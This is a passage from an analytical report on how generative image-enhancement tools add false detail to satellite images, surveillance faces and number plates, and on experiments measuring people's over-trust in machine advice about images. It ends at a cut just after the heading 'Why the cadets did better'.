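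Another approach is to have an AI model that can interpret pictures rate the false detail. Ren, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Score*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the coarse input, the enhanced picture and the original, and prompted it for a rating from 1 (severe false detail) to 5 (none), with reasons. In one case, the reason it gave was that the tool had added people and posters to the side of a train. Eleven people rated 276 of the same outputs. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human average about as much as individual raters' did.

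Ren and colleagues then used GPT-4o to rate 12,000 outputs from four programs. Sharper outputs tended to get worse ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.22. Plain interpolation, which they rated separately, scored 4.67 out of 5 on the same test pictures, while the worst generative program averaged 2.45. These ratings are GPT-4o's judgments, but they fit the theory that making images more realistic makes them less accurate. The researchers also instructed GPT-4o not to count blur or missing detail. That makes sense for a phone camera, but an analyst would want to know if the tool had smoothed away a rifle.

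Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, count losses as well as additions. Their method has an AI model write short questions and answers about the original picture, such as "What is the wall made of?" and "brick". The model then calculates how much each picture $I$ supports the answer:

$$s(I) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid I, \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

The second term removes credit for answers that anyone could guess without looking, such as "green" for the colour of grass. If the enhanced picture supports "brick" much less than the original does, the tool has lost or changed the bricks. The model then repeats this with questions about the enhanced picture. If the original supports an answer much less than the enhanced picture does, the tool has added something. The final score is the sum of the losses and the additions.

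To check this against human opinion, Ryou and colleagues shrank 90 ordinary photographs to a quarter of their width and height, enlarged them again with six generative programs, and showed the 540 results to 200 people. Each result received about 20 ratings of how severe its false detail was.

| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.010 |
| LPIPS | 0.083 |
| PSNR | 0.162 |
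| AI model asked directly for a rating | 0.497 |
| Same model with Ren and colleagues' instructions | 0.543 |
| VHA | 0.618 |
| VHA+ (a small network trained to imitate VHA) | 0.659 |

The imitation outperformed the method it imitates. It also takes 17 milliseconds per pair of pictures, compared with 101 seconds for the original, so a developer could use it on every picture in a large test.

Correlations of 0.6 are much better than 0.01, but they still leave many pictures in the wrong order. The raters also judged everyday photographs for how bad the changes looked. A changed letter on a shop sign looks bad to almost everyone, but most people would not notice if the shape of a vehicle's rear deck, seen from above, changed enough to turn one model of tank into another.

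A further risk is that tools trained to do well on these scores may learn to improve the scores without reducing false detail. Ryou and colleagues retrained one program to do well on VHA+ combined with a measure of picture quality. On one set of test photographs, its VHA+ score for false detail fell by 31%, but its VHA score, which the training had not used directly, fell by only 7%. The improvement in VHA+ was probably partly a real reduction in false detail and partly an effect of training on that score.

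### Tests on satellite and aerial pictures

Pekel and Kayitakire compared the output of a commercial tool that sharpens Sentinel-2 pictures with much sharper pictures of the same places. In one pair, the tool had turned a solar farm into farmland, replacing the regular rows and straight edges of the panels with the soft, irregular textures of fields. They attributed this to too few solar farms in the training pictures. In other pairs, a row of trees lost its shape, and the sharp edge between a forest and a meadow became gradual.

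These examples don't show how often the tool makes such mistakes. The supplier volunteered them while it was still developing the product, so a later version may well draw solar panels correctly. But that version would presumably make similar mistakes with the next kind of structure too new to appear in its training images.

Pekel and Kayitakire also cite a rule of thumb from earlier research that scaling factors should not exceed 4. The limit is approximate, since large, uniform cereal fields may tolerate a higher factor and a patchwork of small farms may need a lower one. But some proposals go far beyond it. Checking field borders for farm subsidies requires images at about 0.5 m resolution. Starting from Sentinel-2's 10 m images, a tool would need a scaling factor of 20 and would have to produce 400 pixels for every one the satellite recorded. Pekel and Kayitakire suggest that an agency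 could instead buy 1 m images and double their resolution.

Staying at a factor of 4 doesn't make a picture safe either, because some details can't be recovered even then. Iagaru and colleagues showed this by applying their method of pasting in rival details to 2.5 m pictures. They could change buildings from good condition to bad, and the result still looked realistic. So no tool can tell from the 10 m picture alone which condition the buildings are in, which would be a serious problem for anyone using such a picture to assess bomb damage. When they tried to remove a group of houses the same way, they could only blur it, because the houses do register at 10 m.

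The search for rival scenes used more than 160,000 image patches, each 40 m across and covering only 16 recorded pixels. One recording of forest, for example, was also consistent with farmland. The generative tool tested had worst-case errors close to the smallest that any tool could achieve, apparently because it produced images near the middle of the possibilities, which made them somewhat less sharp.

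#### Can software use the enhanced pictures?

Retnanto and colleagues argue that testers should judge enhanced images by their usefulness rather than their appearance. Their tool, SEN4X, combines images from eight Sentinel-2 passes over the same place with a prior learned from sharp images, mixing multi-frame fusion with generative enhancement. It sharpens images of Hanoi from 10 m to 2.5 m resolution. A separate network, trained on real sharp images, then labels every pixel as building, water, forest or one of four other land types.

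The main measure is overlap. For each type of land, it is the area that both the network and the human mapmakers labeled as that type, divided by the area that at least one of them did. A perfect map scores 1.

| Picture given to the network | Mean overlap | Building pixels found | Water pixels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real sharp picture | 0.663 | 91% | 90% |
| SEN4X | 0.516 | 69% | 85% |
| Learned prior, one pass | 0.489 | 67% | 85% |
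| Fusion of eight passes, weaker prior | 0.387 | 44% | 76% |
| Interpolation | 0.278 | 24% | 38% |

Enhancement clearly helped here, which is good evidence that it does more than make pictures prettier. SEN4X closed about three-fifths of the gap in overlap between interpolation and a real sharp picture. With SEN4X, the network did almost as well on lakes and rivers as it did with the real picture, but it missed 31% of the building pixels, against 9% with the real picture. Errors were concentrated in small structures such as houses and roads, which are usually what people want a sharper picture to show.

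Two features of the test make enhancement look better than it might elsewhere. The labelling network was trained on sharp pictures, so the interpolated ones were unlike its training data, and a network trained on coarse pictures might have narrowed the gap. SEN4X was also trained on other parts of Hanoi, so the figures may not hold in a city whose roofs and streets look different.

The Hanoi results also show that a low false-detail score isn't enough, because a tool can get one by drawing hardly any buildings. Retnanto and colleagues used OpenSR-test, a published benchmark that scores false detail and missing detail separately. Interpolation had the least false detail (0.236, against 0.286 for SEN4X) but the most missing detail (0.572, against 0.331). The fusion tool with the weaker prior had the best PSNR and less false detail than SEN4X, yet the labelling network did much worse with its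 pictures.

In *InfScene-SR*, Sun, Que and colleagues (2026) report a much smaller gap. They reduced the resolution of aerial photographs of the Californian coast from 0.6 m to 3 m, used a diffusion model to enlarge them by a factor of 5, and gave the result to a network that maps iceplant, an invasive plant. The overlap between the network's map and an expert's was within 0.003 of the overlap with the original photographs as input.

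This doesn't mean that their tool is better than SEN4X, because the blur was artificial and the training pictures came from neighbouring counties in the same year. Iceplant also spreads in mats, so a 3 m picture may already contain most of what a network needs to find it. The fine texture could be wrong in every mat without affecting the map.

The same paper shows how arbitrary generated detail can be. Diffusion models work on small squares, so Sun and colleagues had to cut their scene into tiles. When the model processed each tile separately, neighbouring tiles differed in texture and brightness, and the contrast across the joins was about five times as high as in a real photograph. Their method makes overlapping tiles match at every step, which removes the joins. This helps mapmakers, but it also removes a visible sign that the detail was arbitrary.

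Sarmad, Kampffmeyer and Salberg (2025), in *DiffFuSR*, report that their tool produces less false detail than earlier ones on the OpenSR benchmark. It sharpens 12 of Sentinel-2's spectral bands, several of them invisible to the eye, to 2.5 m. It first enhances the red, green and blue bands with a diffusion model, then uses the result to guide the sharpening of the rest, some of which start at 60 m. This creates a problem for analysts that has little to do with the error rate. An analyst who sees a shed in both visible light and infrared would normally count that as two observations. After this processing, the infrared shed may be there only because the tool had already added one to the visible-light image.

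### A good average and a wrong object

The average score for a test can hide failures on whole pictures, just as the average for a single picture hid the imaginary vehicle on the empty road. Suppose a test includes 9,980 lorries and 20 missile launchers, and the tool draws them all as lorries. It is right 99.8% of the time and wrong about every launcher. The solar farms are a real example. Most of the countryside isn't covered in solar panels, so a tool that turns solar farms into fields can still score well over a whole region.

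Averaging scores by type of object keeps a common type from dominating the result. In the Hanoi test, a map that labels every pixel as cropland gets 31% of the pixels right, but its mean overlap is only 0.045, because cropland is one of seven equally weighted types and the map misses the other six completely. The average only reveals failures on types that the tester thought to list. "Building" covers both a hospital and an ammunition store, so a tool could score well on buildings while regularly making one look like the other.

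Rare objects are also hard to test because there are so few of them. A tool that draws 30 out of 30 launchers correctly could still have an error rate of about 10%, since a tool with that error rate would get all 30 right about 4% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 launchers without a single mistake. The launchers would also have to vary in camouflage, angle and background, because near-identical examples would add little evidence.

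This matters more for targeting than for most other uses. Someone mapping crops across a province can tolerate errors that cancel out, but a strike depends on a single object, often an unusual one.

### Confidence maps and when they fail

False detail would be much less of a problem if analysts could tell which parts of an image were guesses. Developers usually try to identify these parts by running a generative tool many times on the same recording and mapping how much each pixel varies between runs. A pixel that comes out at 200 every time has a variance of zero, and the map marks it as certain. If it comes out at 0 in half the runs and at 200 in the other half, its variance is 10,000 and the map marks it as doubtful, so an analyst can treat it with suspicion.

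However, the map measures only how consistent the tool's outputs are from run to run. A tool trained on very few images of solar farms may draw a field in place of one in every run, and the map will then mark the field as certain. Iagaru and colleagues warn that such maps can show false detail as high-confidence when the tool's outputs don't match the true range of scenes.

One of the researchers' networks turned a handwritten 4 into a 9. They shrank the false 9, added slightly different noise to it 50 times, and enlarged each copy again. All of the results were closer to the 9 than to the 4, so anyone who took that stability as a sign of accuracy would have been confident of the wrong digit. In one of their Sentinel-2 tests, by contrast, 11 runs of a diffusion model on one recording gave noticeably different details. An uncertainty map would rightly have marked these details as doubtful,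 but none of the 11 pictures matched the scene that the researchers had used as the truth, so looking through them would not have led an analyst to the right answer.

Pixel variance can also draw attention to the wrong places. Leaves and gravel come out differently in every run, but these differences don't matter. A map of pixel variance could therefore show high uncertainty over a wood and none over the vehicle parked beside it.

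Planet, an American satellite company, offers a confidence layer with SuperRes, a product that sharpens the company's 3 m images to 2 m and was trained on more than 120,000 image pairs. The scaling factor is only 1.5, or 2.25 output pixels for each recorded one, which is a good reason to expect fewer errors than from a tool that starts from Sentinel-2 images. The confidence layer's value depends on how well its figures match ground truth. About 90% of the features given 90% confidence should exist, not just on average but also for the kind of place and object the user cares about.

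Another option is to train a second network to look for false detail. Kim and colleagues did this with their doctored brain scans, giving the network only the recording and the enhanced picture. It ranked a doctored scan as more suspicious than a clean one 91% of the time when the false detail contradicted the recording, and 77% when it agreed. On the outputs of real enhancement programs, the figure was 73%. False detail that agrees with the recording can't be detected by comparing the two, so to reach 77% the network had presumably learned what HalluGen's patches look like, or what brains usually look like. If so, it relies on a prior of its own and might well flag a real but unusual feature as false.

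### Drone video, thermal cameras and military vehicles

None of these experiments was designed to test drone video, thermal pictures or military vehicles, so applying their results to a drone strike takes some guesswork. The Californian photographs come closest, because they are aerial images in which a car covers about two dozen pixels.

Drone video offers hundreds of frames for multi-frame fusion, and the Hanoi test suggests that combining images from even eight satellite passes, days apart, helps. But the vehicle may be moving, and the radio link may compress the video heavily before enhancement. Tests that start by cleanly shrinking sharp photographs are a poor guide to how enhancement handles either problem.

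The main worry with thermal cameras is the training pictures. A network trained on daylight photographs has no examples of a warm engine or a recently fired gun barrel. It might replace them with something closer to its training pictures, much as the farm tool did with solar panels.

Software that detects vehicles could make the same errors as the network that labelled Hanoi. It might find more vehicles in an enhanced picture than in an interpolated one, and still miss many that it would have found in a truly sharp one. An evaluator could settle this for a particular tool by running the same detector on the original, enhanced and truly sharp pictures of the same scenes, and reporting the misses and false alarms separately for each type of vehicle. Separate figures matter because the overall detection rate could go up while the rate for ambulances went down.

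## Software tests: faces and number plates in surveillance footage

In June 2020, someone gave an online tool called Face Depixelizer a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a sharp portrait of a white man, according to VICE's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem*. The tool used PULSE, an algorithm from Duke University that searches the faces a generative network can draw for one that looks realistic and matches the coarse picture when shrunk (Menon et al., 2020, *PULSE*). Many faces can meet those conditions, and the one it found was not Obama's. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020) gave the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as further examples. The university had acknowledged that the portraits "might differ subtly from the real person" in Duke Today's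 *Artificial intelligence makes blurry faces look more 60 times sharper* (2020).

People could recognise the pixelated image of Obama because they already knew his face. The sharp portrait replaced that knowledge with detail based on the network's training, so anyone trying to identify him would have done better with the original.

PULSE is old, so judging current tools by it would be unfair. More recent tests count how often software identifies the right person or car from an enhanced picture. Faces and number plates suit these tests better than buildings do, because each has a single correct answer.

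### How face matching works

A face matcher is a neural network that converts a picture of a face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. ArcFace, a widely used matcher, produces 512 of them. Training pushes the embeddings of one person's pictures together and those of different people apart. To compare two faces, the software calculates the cosine similarity of their embeddings $u$ and $v$:

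$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. If each face were represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

The user chooses a threshold, and the software reports a match when the score is above it. A false match occurs when pictures of two different people score above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two pictures of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

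The tolerable rate of false matches depends on the size of the search. A rate of 1% may be acceptable when comparing one suspect with one picture, but the same rate would produce about 10,000 false matches in a search of a million faces.

### Drawing the hidden half of a face

After social-media users misidentified a masked federal agent from an AI-generated face, Cooper and Farid (2026) tested whether commercial tools can remove a mask. Removing a mask is an extreme case of generative enhancement because the camera recorded little or nothing of the lower face. They first calibrated ArcFace on real photographs. Two pictures of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and pictures of two different people of the same gender and race scored 0.04.

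They then erased the lower half of 400 faces and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to draw each face in full. They gave Grok, which they had to operate by hand, only 80 of the faces. When compared with the original photographs, ChatGPT's faces scored 0.34 on average, Grok's 0.51 and Gemini's 0.52. All three averages are well below 0.71, even though the pose and lighting were identical, which probably raised the scores. However, erasing half the face may have made the task too hard, because a real mask often shows the outline of the jaw.

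To deal with both problems, Cooper and Farid found news photographs of 91 US senators wearing masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The table combines the results from the two tools. It also gives results for AdaFace, a newer face matcher, and the number of wrong matches each threshold would produce in a database of a million faces.

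| False match rate | Wrong matches per million faces | Senators missed by ArcFace | Senators missed by AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 8.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 28.6% | 23.1% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 40.7% | 33.8% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 52.3% | 44.5% |

The researchers estimate that ArcFace would wrongly reject fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of real photographs of the same person, even at the strictest threshold.

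If the masked person were in the database of a million, ArcFace at the strictest threshold would find them 48% of the time and would also return one wrong person on average, so about a third of its matches would be correct. At the loosest threshold, it would find them 92% of the time but would also return 10,000 wrong people.

Even this calculation may be optimistic, because it assumes that a generated face matches strangers no more often than a real photograph does. Cooper and Farid measured how often the tools' faces failed to match the right person, but not how often they matched the wrong one, which is the error that gets an innocent person named. They also didn't report how well the masked photographs matched without unmasking, so the figures don't show whether unmasking helped or hurt. Because senators are famous, their faces may have been in the tools' training data, an advantage the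 tools would seldom have with an unknown suspect.

The results also varied from run to run. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same photograph of one senator 100 times, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Gemini's ranged from 0.21 to 0.36. The strictest threshold works out at roughly 0.4, so only some of ChatGPT's faces would have matched the senator. An investigator could therefore get a name largely by generating faces until a search returns one, and a report that includes only the last face would not show the earlier attempts.

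### Restoring faces before matching

Surveillance cameras often record faces that are blurred or turned away. In *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, Norman and Farid (2024) tested whether sharpening such faces helps software match them. They tried 12 enhancement methods with two face matchers, ArcFace and FaceNet, according to Biometric Update's *New international standard covers forensic biometrics in lab and field environments*. Enhancing pictures indiscriminately did not improve matching.

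In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), Norman and Farid next tested whether turning faces to the front helps facial recognition. They used a line-up test they had developed with Agarwal in *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023). For each source picture, software assembles a line-up of another picture of the same person and the five most similar faces in a large collection. The facial recognition system passes if it ranks the picture of the same person first. Guessing would succeed one time in six, but the lookalikes make the test harder than one using random strangers.

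The researchers first restored every line-up picture with CFR-GAN, which rotates the face and fills in hidden parts. ArcFace's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 80.4%. With NextFace, which builds a 3D model of the head, accuracy fell to 43.4%, although the faces looked plausible.

They then ran CFR-GAN's output through CodeFormer, which redraws the features from a learned stock of facial details. They report that the combination moved the right person up the ranking in 31.9% of 30,535 line-ups. But they knew which line-ups the matcher had got wrong, as a detective would not, and could choose to restore only those.

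For a more realistic test, Norman and Farid trained a classifier to predict failures from the source picture. It flagged 3,470 line-ups, of which 3,178 were real failures. Restoration corrected 221 of those failures but spoiled 31 of the 292 line-ups that had been right. The net gain was 190 line-ups in a test set of 48,965, or about 0.4 percentage points.

In this experiment, the programs restored the line-up faces but not the source picture. Police would normally do the reverse, enhancing the unknown face and comparing it with clean mugshots, so the size of the loss may differ in real cases.

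Results from surveillance video count against CodeFormer. Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024), in *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, converted matching scores into likelihood ratios, which state how many times more probable a score is if the two pictures show the same person than if they don't. The standard measure of how well such ratios perform is a cost:

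$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{same person}} \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{LR}\right) + \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{different people}} \log_2(1+LR)\right]$$

If the software reports a ratio of 1,000, this adds about 0.001 to the cost before averaging when the pictures show the same person and about 10 when they don't, so confident errors raise the cost sharply. Running faces through CodeFormer before comparing them increased the cost, and the researchers advise against using it for this purpose. The cost can rise because the ratios are more misleading or because they distinguish people less well, so the increase doesn't by itself prove overconfidence. *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* (Geradts, van Lierop and Kombrink, 2026) repeats the finding, but Geradts worked on both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

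In an example from NIST, a face from a security camera matched the right person's mugshot, with a low score. After AI enhancement changed the shape of the mouth and added detail around the eyes, the mugshot no longer appeared among the candidates. NIST also warns that enhancement can produce high-scoring matches to the wrong person.

### A large gain in a study with Dubai Police

Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, report almost the opposite. Enhancement raised ArcFace's accuracy from 29.1% to 84.5%. The study, which Dubai Police funded and helped carry out, used two photographs each of 3,000 people. The researchers damaged one photograph of each person in seven ways, restored it with a diffusion model and compared it with the other. Accuracy rose from 4.8% to 90.5% for Gaussian blur and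 from 4.8% to 52.4% for repeated JPEG compression.

The overall average includes an eighth condition, the undamaged originals, which scored 100% before and after enhancement. Excluding them lowers the average after enhancement slightly, to 82.3%, but lowers the average before enhancement more, to 21.1%, so the gain rises to 61 percentage points.

The number of faces is a more serious problem. Every accuracy rate in the breakdown by type of damage is a multiple of 1/21, after rounding. For example, 4.8% is 1/21, 52.4% is 11/21 and 90.5% is 19/21. This would be an extraordinary coincidence with 3,000 people in each condition, so it seems much more likely that the rates come from 21 faces. In that case, the true rate for compressed pictures could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 72%, whereas the paper gives a margin of less than 1.5 points either way for the overall gain. Even so, the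 change from 1 face in 21 to 19 in 21 is too large to be luck.

The study also describes comparing each damaged face only with another picture of the same person. Software that declared every pair a match would score 100% on such a test. The paper reports that precision, the share of declared matches that are correct, rose to 98%, but it does not explain where the false matches came from. If the diffusion model makes faces more alike, it could raise accuracy on this test while causing the software to wrongly match more pictures of different people.

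Finally, Ugail and colleagues simulated the damage, mostly one kind at a time. A real security camera can blur, compress and underexpose the same face at once. They acknowledge this limitation and recommend tests on real footage.

### Number plates

Number plates allow a better test on real footage. Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, filmed cars on a Brazilian road at a distance and close to the camera. The close pictures show what is really on the plates in the distant ones, so the test needs no simulated blur, and little can change in the short time between them.

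The plate-reading software read all seven characters correctly on 85.2% of the close pictures but only 2.2% of the distant ones. The best enhancement programs raised the rate for distant pictures to 29.9%. Enhancing five distant pictures of each plate and taking a majority vote on each character raised it to 42.3%. The vote uses information from five pictures instead of one, so the last gain isn't due to enhancement alone.

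*ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026), which used an expanded version of the same collection, suggests that enhancement may not be necessary. The competition gave 99 teams five distant pictures of each of 3,000 plates. The winners trained an enhancement network together with a reader and got 82.13% of the plates right. The third-place team fed the distant pictures straight into its readers and got 80.17%. The 80% is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 42%, because the test plates and training data differed. But if a reader trained on blurry plates can do this well without enhancement, much of the rise from 2.2% to 29.9% may have come from making blurry plates look more like what the reader was trained on.

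#### What a layout prior adds

Number plates follow set formats, which software can use as a prior. Older Brazilian plates have three letters followed by four digits. The newer Mercosur plates have three letters, a digit, a letter and two digits. If a blurred character could be 8 or B and its position allows only letters, it must be B.

Nascimento, Laroca and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing License Plate Super-Resolution*, built the expected layout of letters and digits into an enhancement network. During training, the network is penalised whenever plate-reading software finds a digit where the true plate has a letter, or the reverse. The network raised the software's success rate from 1.1% to 49.8% on simulated low-quality plates and from 9.9% to 39.5% on real ones. The penalty was one of several training rules, which also targeted commonly confused characters. With all of these rules removed,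 the success rate on simulated plates was 45.9%, so the layout penalty contributed at most about four percentage points.

The prior can also produce a wrong number that looks valid. The two Brazilian layouts differ only in the fifth character. If the software misclassifies an older-style plate, ABC1834, as a Mercosur plate, it may turn the 8 into a B and show ABC1B34, a correctly formed number that could belong to someone else's car.

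The layout also cannot help to choose between two letters. In the 2025 tests, enhancement turned a W into a K, and a B into an R or an H. Each result was a legible letter where a letter belonged, so a viewer could not have spotted the error from the layout.

French number plates never use I, O or U, so *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) uses a rule that changes these to J, D and V in letter positions. An I must be a misreading, but the true letter could be L or T instead of J. Applying format rules more strictly when combining readings lowered the score from 9.62 to 9.51 out of 10 because it discarded some correct readings.

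What helped was leaving doubtful characters blank. Their competition awarded two points for a correct character, took one away for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank. If $p$ is the chance of being right, guessing pays only when

$$2p - (1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Setting the software to leave a blank below that level improved the score by 0.11. An investigation needs a much higher threshold. If naming the wrong car does ten times as much harm as reading a character correctly does good, the software should leave a blank unless its confidence is at least 91%.

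This works only if the software is clearly more confident in its correct readings than in its wrong ones, and often it isn't. Laroca and colleagues measured the gap between each team's average confidence in the two. It was only 6.67 percentage points for the winners and 2.38 for the third-placed team. The winners misread 536 of the 3,000 plates, and their confidence scores would have been little help in identifying which ones.

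### Why the studies disagree

The face studies differ greatly in how much restoration could improve the results. Before restoration, ArcFace got 89.7% of Norman and Farid's line-ups right, so there were far more correct answers to spoil than errors to fix. ArcFace recognised only about a fifth of the faces that Ugail and colleagues had damaged, so restoration could spoil few correct answers. The tools also differed, and some of the gap between the results may reflect a better enhancement model.

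The tests also had different criteria for success. In Ugail and colleagues' method, an enhanced face passed if it was similar enough to another picture of the same person. In a line-up, it also had to be more similar to that picture than to pictures of five lookalikes. A program that makes every face slightly more average could do well on the first test and badly on the second, because it removes the small differences between lookalikes.

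Simulated damage probably explains part of the disagreement as well. Plate readers correctly read 93.9% of plates enhanced by one program, LPSRGAN, on a simulated benchmark, but only 19.6% of the real Brazilian plates. The two tests used different plate collections and readers, so the difference between simulated and real blur may not explain the whole drop. Still, a police force would be unwise to expect 84.5% from its own cameras. It could check by running its matcher on original and enhanced footage of volunteers, and counting false matches as well as misses.

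My best guess from these results is that enhancement can help face-matching software with pictures too damaged for it to use, if enough of the face survives, but tends to make matching worse when the software already works well on the original.

### Better matching does not make the face accurate

Even if enhancement did improve face matching, the enhanced face could still mislead people. Matching software reduces a face to 512 numbers, which a small scar may barely affect. If the enhancement program gets the general structure right but adds a false scar, the matching software can still find the right person. But a witness who remembers the attacker's smooth cheek may rule that person out, or a juror may treat the scar as proof against someone else who has one.

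The gain might also come from changes that don't help people. A matcher trained on clean photographs may perform better after a program removes video noise, even if a human examiner could already make out the face despite the noise. These experiments tested matching software, not people, so their accuracy figures do not apply to a detective or juror looking at the same enhanced picture.

With one of the best programs in the 2025 Brazilian tests, the plate reader got at least five of the seven characters right on 77.1% of number plates, but all seven on only 29.9%. That leaves 47.2% of plates with one or two characters wrong. Those readings could still help police narrow a list of cars, especially if they also know the make and colour, but anyone who assumed the whole number was correct would be looking for the wrong car.

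## Experiments with soldiers, analysts and the public: trust in machine advice about images

Psychologists have run many experiments on how people respond to a machine's advice about a picture, such as a label that reads "enemy", but hardly any on how people respond to a picture that a machine has altered. Most of the evidence on whether viewers trust machines too much therefore comes from experiments on advice, and only part of it applies to enhanced pictures.

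### How experimenters measure automation bias

In a typical experiment, each participant looks at a picture and gives an answer, such as "enemy aircraft". Advice then appears, which the experimenter has made wrong on some trials, and the participant keeps the answer or changes it. Because the experimenter knows what each picture shows, the trials give a rate of automation bias:

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{\text{switches from right to wrong}}{\text{trials with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

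If 100 participants start out right and get wrong advice, and 20 of them switch, the rate is 20%. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it:

$$\text{algorithm aversion} = \frac{\text{refusals to switch from wrong to right}}{\text{trials with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

An experimenter needs to measure both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because someone who ignores every machine has no automation bias. Ignoring a machine can also be deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected that identification.

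A simpler design doesn't ask people for an answer before they see the advice, and compares people who get wrong advice with people who get none. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes one such experiment, in which participants classified 60 simulated tissue samples by their mix of dark and light cells. Above each sample was a label attributed to a fictitious AI. The labels were right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten samples of one particular mixture.

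In a later experiment on the same task, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people working alone misclassified only 4% of the samples that the AI got wrong, while people who saw the AI's labels misclassified 35% of them. The cells were in plain view and almost everyone could classify them unaided, so this is a very clear case of automation bias. Among people who saw the labels, error rates had a standard deviation of 39 percentage points, which suggests that some followed the wrong label nearly every time and others hardly ever did.

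### Friend or enemy: the public and West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, applied the two-answer design to a military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

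After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five easier rounds, the visible parts were enough to determine the answer. In the five harder rounds, something completely covered one of the three features. After giving a first answer, people received advice from "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", which had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Each kind of adviser was right in half of its conditions and wrong in the other half. In a ninth condition, people received no advice and their first answer was final.

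People who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who identified none correctly. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

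These rates show how often participants switched, not how often they were wrong. Since the advice was right half the time, someone who switched less often was not necessarily using it better. Participants identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, and tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so some of the switching was probably sensible.

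Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after advice | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
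| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, sex, practice score, background in AI and attitudes towards it. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, 23% for the public and 14% for cadets, and the paper does not explain why these differ from the adjusted figures. In both sets of figures, cadets switched roughly 40% less often than the public.

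Neither the cadets nor the public responded very differently to an AI than to a human analyst. But cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to that description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and officers should respond this way to honest information about testing. In this experiment, though, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The same habit could make an officer more likely to believe a supplier's unfounded claim that its sharpened images are reliable.

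#### Did both groups really ignore good advice?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, but the trial counts suggest a different reading. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people should produce about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice and 236 cadets about 524. The paper's totals, 1,592 and 516, are close to these figures, so they seem to include every such round, even those in which the AI and the participant agreed from the start.

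If so, a cadet who correctly answered "enemy", saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 44% and 45% would then mostly reflect people who were right from the start, and would be weak evidence of aversion to AI advice.

The same problem would make automation bias look smaller than it was, because wrong advice can't mislead someone whose first answer is already wrong. If people's first answers were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice misled the public in about 35% of the cases where their first answer was right, and cadets in about 11%. By this rough calculation, the cadets' advantage is larger than in the published figures.

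#### Why the cadets did better

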